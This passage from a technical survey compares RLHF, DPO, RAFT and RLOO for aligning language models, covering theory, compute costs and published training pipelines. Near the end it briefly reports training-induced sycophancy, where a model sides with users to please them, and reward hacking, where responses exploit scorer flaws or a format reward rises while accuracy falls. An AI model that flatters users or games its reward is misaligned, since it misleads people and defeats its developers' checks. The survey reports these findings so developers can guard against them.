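Tang and colleagues concluded from their ablations that fresh samples were valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain how the samples help when a model trained on the old data labels them. Their own hypothesis survived every test, but they tested it on one main task with fairly small models. It also predicts that the gap will close with enough human data. They did not observe this, and suggest that the dataset was too small.

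### When the network can't express the answer

The equivalence theorem also fails if the policy or the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the correct answer. Shi and colleagues worked out which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. "RLHF" here means training a reward model and then finding the best policy for it.

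| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Gopalan and colleagues give an example of the second row. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a third of the time, for an average reward of 2. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward.

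Suppose almost all the pairs compare the first response with the third. People prefer the first response 73% of the time, and DPO matches that rate by setting θ = 1/β. With β = 2, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward falls to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ in the other direction and raise the average to about 2.13. If most pairs compared the first response with the second, DPO would also move θ in the right direction.

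The reference model in this example covers every response well (C = 3), and the data are unlimited and unbiased, so good coverage is not enough on its own. This doesn't contradict the guarantee from Song and colleagues, because that guarantee assumes DPO has learned an accurate implicit reward, which a one-parameter policy can't do.

The third row favours DPO. If the reward model is too simple to capture what people want, RLHF optimises the wrong goal, while DPO can still learn the right policy directly from the pairs. This could matter when developers use a small reward model to save money. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. In the last row, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO because its pairs come from the current policy's responses. But when only the policy is too limited, fresh samples don't always let DPO match RLHF.

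Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using online DPO. RLHF performed better when the reward model was perfect and half of the policy's layers were frozen, while DPO performed better when the policy was fully trainable and only the reward model's last layers could learn. They argue that real policies are more likely to be misspecified than reward models of the same size, because the policy's target is more complex. That is plausible, but nobody can directly check whether a large language model can express its optimal policy.

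Limited data can make the methods perform differently even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n. If d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log(d)/n is about fourteen times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants. However, achieving the smaller error requires an estimator designed to find the few relevant features, which is impractical at scale. The error bound for a practical version shrinks more slowly, and is no better than d/n when the dataset is large enough for the DPO proof to apply.

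In a more realistic test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, ordinary reward models also learned preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

### Disputed conditions for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have the same objective if and only if the optimal RLHF policy gives each chosen response more often than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response 99 times as often as the chosen one, the chosen response's reward is one point higher, and β = 0.5. RLHF multiplies the chosen response's odds by e² ≈ 7.4, so the optimal policy still gives the rejected response about 13 times as often.

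This condition is too strict if the data record how often people prefer each response. A one-point lead means that 73% of people prefer the chosen response, and the DPO loss for that rate is also lowest when the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. DPO and RLHF then agree, even though both policies still favour the worse response. Gopalan et al. and Shi et al. prove this agreement for networks that can express the solution. The methods diverge when each pair has one fixed label, because DPO keeps raising the odds of the chosen response. The example still shows that a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the policy gives the chosen response more often than the rejected one.

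*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limitation of DPO, IPO and related losses. If the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, these losses can't improve it where it is poor without making it worse where it is ideal. Training starts with a log-ratio gap of zero on every prompt, and the losses push the gap away from zero whether or not the model needs to improve on that prompt. This doesn't explain why online RLHF does better, because its optimal policy also moves away from the reference model wherever responses differ in reward.

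### Proposed repairs

If offline DPO fails because nothing restrains it on unseen responses, adding a restraint there should help. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples to the ordinary DPO loss. The samples need no labels, so HyPO requires no reward model. The table shows results on TL;DR, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three runs.

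| Pythia model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL | HyPO's KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 42.2 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | 44.4 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 30.7% to 28.4%. On TL;DR it still had a lower win rate than PPO, so drift from the reference model probably explains only part of the online advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that separate reward models may also generalise better, which would fit Swamy and colleagues' results.

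Developers can counter likelihood displacement by changing the data or the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, and DPO then increased the refusal rate instead of reducing it. This filter worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, also prevented the refusal rate from falling but raised it less. Yang and colleagues instead add a constraint that pushes the policy to give the chosen response more often than the rejected one.

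Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO for policies too limited to express some reward differences. It adds an adjustable number to each training response's implicit reward, so the policy doesn't have to distort its probabilities to fit those differences. A penalty keeps these numbers from absorbing differences that the policy should learn. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They compared AuxDPO only with other offline methods, so these results don't show whether it would match online RLHF.

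## What does each method cost, and when is each a reasonable choice?

DPO on an existing dataset needs the least compute of the three methods, because the policy generates nothing during training. RAFT and RLOO both have to generate and score new responses. RAFT then trains on fewer of them, but this saves little time when most of it goes to generation, as it does for models that write long chains of reasoning.

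### Models in memory

PPO keeps four models in memory, RLOO three and DPO two, while RAFT can load one at a time.

Counting models understates the difference between PPO and RLOO, because a model in training takes far more memory than a frozen one. A common setup with the Adam optimiser stores about 16 bytes for each trained parameter (the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages) and 2 bytes for each frozen one. If every model has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

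| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
| RLOO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO, reference outputs computed in advance | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| RAFT, during fine-tuning | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These figures exclude memory for intermediate results and generation. Removing the value network cuts PPO's total by 44%, although it is only one of the four models.

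DPO can train without keeping the reference model in memory because its responses are fixed. The program computes the reference model's log-probabilities once, stores two numbers per pair and unloads the model. Under the assumptions above, this reduces peak memory by 11%. Lambert says it halves peak memory, but it halves only the number of model copies. RLOO can't do the same because it generates its responses during training.

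With verifiable rewards, RAFT and RLOO don't need memory for a reward model. But *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that running the program that checks the outputs can take more computing time than any other step if the code is slow or the test suites are large.

### An example with 100,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts, each with an existing preference pair. With k = 4 samples per prompt, RAFT and RLOO each generate 400,000 responses in one pass through the prompts. RAFT trains on 100,000 of them and RLOO on all 400,000. DPO generates no responses and trains on the 200,000 in the existing pairs.

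*mSFT* (2026) uses the standard estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and counts both responses in a DPO pair. Running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The unit in the table's last column is one such run over one response, so training on a response takes three units. The values in that column hold if all responses are equally long and the reward model is as large as the policy.

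| Method | Generated | Scored | Run through the reference model | Trained on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 2.4 million |
| Online DPO, best and worst of four | 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| RAFT | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 1.1 million |
| DPO on existing pairs | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.8 million |

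If the developer has no reward model, training one on the 100,000 pairs adds 0.6 million to each of the first three rows. That is nearly the total for the DPO run, although the developer can reuse the reward model.

By this count, generation makes up only a sixth of RLOO's compute. Its share of GPU time is usually much larger, because a model writes one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently than processing a finished text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this for Olmo 3's "Think" models, which reason before answering. Their responses during reinforcement learning averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the matching training step, and the GPUs assigned to training sat idle about 75% of the time.

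RAFT's smaller training set saves little time when generation takes much longer than training. If generating 400,000 responses takes eight hours and training on all of them takes one, RLOO needs nine hours. RAFT, which trains on a quarter of them, needs eight and a quarter. These totals exclude scoring time.

The same measurements give the GPU-hours for the final DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) runs:

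| Olmo 3 model | DPO | RL, training | RL, generation | RL total ÷ DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 |

The ratios partly reflect how long the developers chose to run each stage, and the rewards were mostly verifiable, so the ratios are only a rough guide to RLOO with a reward model. They also understate the compute DPO needs, because they leave out generating its response pairs, which a developer can avoid only by using existing pairs. The Olmo team spent another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on slower chips, generating data for SFT and DPO and filtering prompts for reinforcement learning.

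All of this is still small compared with pretraining. *mSFT* puts post-training as a whole at 0.3% to 0.5% of the compute for OLMo 2. For Olmo 3 32B Think, from the next generation, DPO and reinforcement learning used about 6% of the energy of the final training runs.

### Equal steps, equal samples or equal compute?

Which method looks better can depend on what the researchers hold equal. If each training step in the example uses 100 prompts, one pass takes 1,000 steps for every method. After the same number of steps, RLOO has trained on four times as many responses as RAFT and used three times as much compute as DPO, so a comparison at equal steps favours RLOO.

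Holding the number of generated responses equal doesn't change the comparison between RLOO and RAFT when both use the same k. It would help REINFORCE with one sample per prompt, which could go through the prompts four times, or use four times as many prompts, to match a method with k = 4. The comparison doesn't apply to DPO on existing pairs, because DPO generates no responses.

With the compute used for one RLOO pass, RAFT could raise k from 4 to about 10, and DPO could make three passes or train a policy three times as large. For DPO, the larger policy is probably the better use of the compute, because further passes over the same pairs might only cause over-optimisation. None of the main comparisons between RLOO and DPO used a larger policy for DPO.

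Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning shows how far these measures can diverge. On the easy prompts, where both methods had the same number of samples, fine-tuning went over its correct samples several times, training on 47.2 million tokens in 6,920 steps. GRPO trained on only 12.4 million tokens in 300 steps, yet led by 8.4 points. On the prompts of mixed difficulty, GRPO trained on more tokens than fine-tuning did, 23.0 million compared with 15.9 million. Chaudhry deliberately left these differences in place because learning from failed samples is part of what distinguishes GRPO.

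### Tuning and inspection

The final run often accounts for the smallest part of the compute. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs, and says the Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations with 7-billion-parameter models. Morrison and colleagues found that DPO experiments for Olmo 3 used 34 times as much GPU time as the final DPO runs, compared with 11 times for reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning experiments used 20 times as much GPU time as the DPO experiments, and much of DPO's practical appeal is that a failed experiment uses little compute.

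DPO still needs tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes trying five learning rates between 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, of which 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. Settings also don't carry over between versions of the loss. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on open models from a group of Swiss institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used β = 0.1 for online DPO and β = 25 for offline DPO, where the loss averaged log-probabilities over the tokens instead of summing them. For a 250-token response, β = 25 in the averaged loss has the same effect as β = 0.1 in the usual loss.

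A different problem appeared with Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO at first made the model less accurate than its SFT starting point. The training code was still applying a rule that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, and after DPO the top-ranked expert had changed for 54% of tokens. With the rule switched off, it changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the responses without harming reasoning.

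RAFT adds choices about k, temperature and how many responses to keep, but its training step is ordinary fine-tuning. RLOO requires generation, scoring and updating to work together, and a fault in any of them can ruin the training run.

Fixed data are also easier to inspect. A developer using DPO can read the pairs before training, and one using RAFT can read the selected responses in each round. RLOO trains the policy on responses as soon as they are generated, so the developer has to log samples and may notice a problem only after it has affected the policy. For rejection sampling, Lambert suggests training a second model on randomly chosen responses from the same pool. If the reward-selected responses give no better result, the scorer isn't helping.

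### What developers do

Most published pipelines combine several of these methods. Llama 3's developers used rejection sampling to build fine-tuning data, and Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the prominent models trained with DPO. Later pipelines add reinforcement learning, but they differ in where they place DPO.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo 3 with DPO before reinforcement learning. In *Olmo 3*, they justify this order by arguing that contrasting good and bad responses improves the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone can achieve and prepares the model for reinforcement learning. For the Instruct models, they also chose preference pairs that encourage short answers, and the models stayed concise during the reinforcement learning that followed.

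The Apertus team first used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then used DPO to improve qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and honesty. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team used only online DPO, sampling 12 responses per prompt. It generated about 2.9 million responses and trained on a sixth of them. Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so the team ran offline DPO first. A large judge model scored the offline pairs, which came from 24 other models. The online stage for this model took less than 12 hours but used 144 computing nodes, 16 of them just for the judge.

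Developers often use rejection sampling between rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's developers started with SFT on worked reasoning, then used reinforcement learning until progress slowed. According to Lambert, they next sampled from that model, kept the best outputs and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. The wider mix made the model useful for general requests, and another round of reinforcement learning refined it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning, run twice, with each stage supplying material for the next. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which successful responses from trial reinforcement learning runs become SFT data.

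*Limite 1B* (2026) gives cost as a reason for alternating reinforcement learning with short SFT stages. Its developers began alternating after training the model on a larger model's outputs and then briefly with DPO. They used SFT to introduce specific skills and reinforcement learning to sharpen them with a small number of expensive updates.

| Model | Order of stages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SFT on rejection-sampled responses, then DPO |
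| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RL, rejection sampling with SFT, RL |
| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, RL |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, RL, online DPO, self-distillation |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, RL, offline DPO, online DPO |
| Limite 1B | Distillation, DPO, then RL alternating with SFT |

Several of the newest large models use a different training recipe. According to Lambert, the developers of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash trained a separate specialist for each domain with SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, then merged the specialists' skills into one model through *on-policy distillation*. In this method, the final model writes responses and learns from how the specialists would have continued them. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 also use this kind of merging. Lambert's outline of the recipe has no separate DPO stage, but he adds that practice still varies widely.

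These choices are weak evidence about which method is best, because developers also choose methods based on what code they already have or how quickly they need results. Lambert thinks DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but says leading developers still use it widely because it is simple.

Results reported stage by stage don't settle the choice of method either, because they show that a stage improved the model but not that another method would have done worse in its place. In the Apertus models, preference training raised the average benchmark score from 49.3% to 54.8% at 8 billion parameters and from 55.3% to 61.2% at 70 billion. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning after DPO added 8 to 13 points on following instructions and 5 to 6 on complex reasoning.

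*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a more informative test, which removes a stage from a chemistry pipeline that runs SFT on the model's own filtered answers and then DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.0% at the start, 37.1% with DPO alone and 42.8% with both stages. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 79.0% at the start, 78.8% with DPO alone and 79.6% with both. Rejection sampling therefore made DPO considerably more effective for the weaker model but barely mattered for the stronger one.

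### When DPO is a reasonable choice

DPO suits a developer with a fixed set of human comparisons, little compute and no system for generating responses during training. Lambert recommends that most people start with DPO on pairs labelled by a strong model. DPO works best when the pairs include responses similar to the policy's own, or when the chosen responses are clearly better.

DPO's main risk is that the model learns unintended behavior from the preference pairs. Much of Olmo 3's preference data labels a large model's response as better than a small model's, without anyone judging the individual pair. DPO can then reinforce any habit that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user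 to please them, more than doubled after DPO. The problem persisted through reinforcement learning, so later training won't necessarily fix what the model learned from flawed pairs. Training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged produced less sycophancy than training only on the large-versus-small pairs.

### When RAFT is a reasonable choice

RAFT suits a developer who has a good scorer and can fine-tune a model but doesn't want to run a full reinforcement learning system. The developer can generate answers overnight on separate machines. The policy must already produce some good answers. RAFT is also a convenient way to turn an expensive model's best outputs into training data for other models.

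Because RAFT keeps the top-scoring response, it tends to pick responses that the scorer overrates. Raising k gives it more good responses to choose from, but also raises the chance that one scores highly because of a flaw in the scorer. Reading the selected responses helps catch obvious faults, such as the emoji that Dong and colleagues found, but a confident factual error is harder to spot.

### When RLOO is a reasonable choice

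RLOO makes sense when the reward is reliable and the developer has the compute to sample continually. A team that already uses reinforcement learning for mathematics or code has less to add, since it has already built the generation system. Lambert expects this to bring more developers back to reinforcement learning for human preferences. If a judge can compare responses but not score them consistently, the developer can use online or semi-online DPO, which uses the same generation system and requires only a judgment of which response in each pair is better.

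A poor reward can do more damage here than in the other methods, because the policy keeps generating new responses and the reward keeps pushing it in the same direction. Chaudhry ran GRPO twice with rewards that ignored whether the answer was correct. With random rewards, accuracy fell from the starting model's 67.3% to 47.7%. With a reward for stating a final answer in the requested format, the share of responses that did so rose from 77% to 99%, but accuracy fell to 63.7%. With the correct reward and the same settings, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Each figure comes from a single run. Because the reward can rise while accuracy falls, a developer using RLOO needs a second measure of quality that is not used in training, and enough saved checkpoints to go back to an earlier one.
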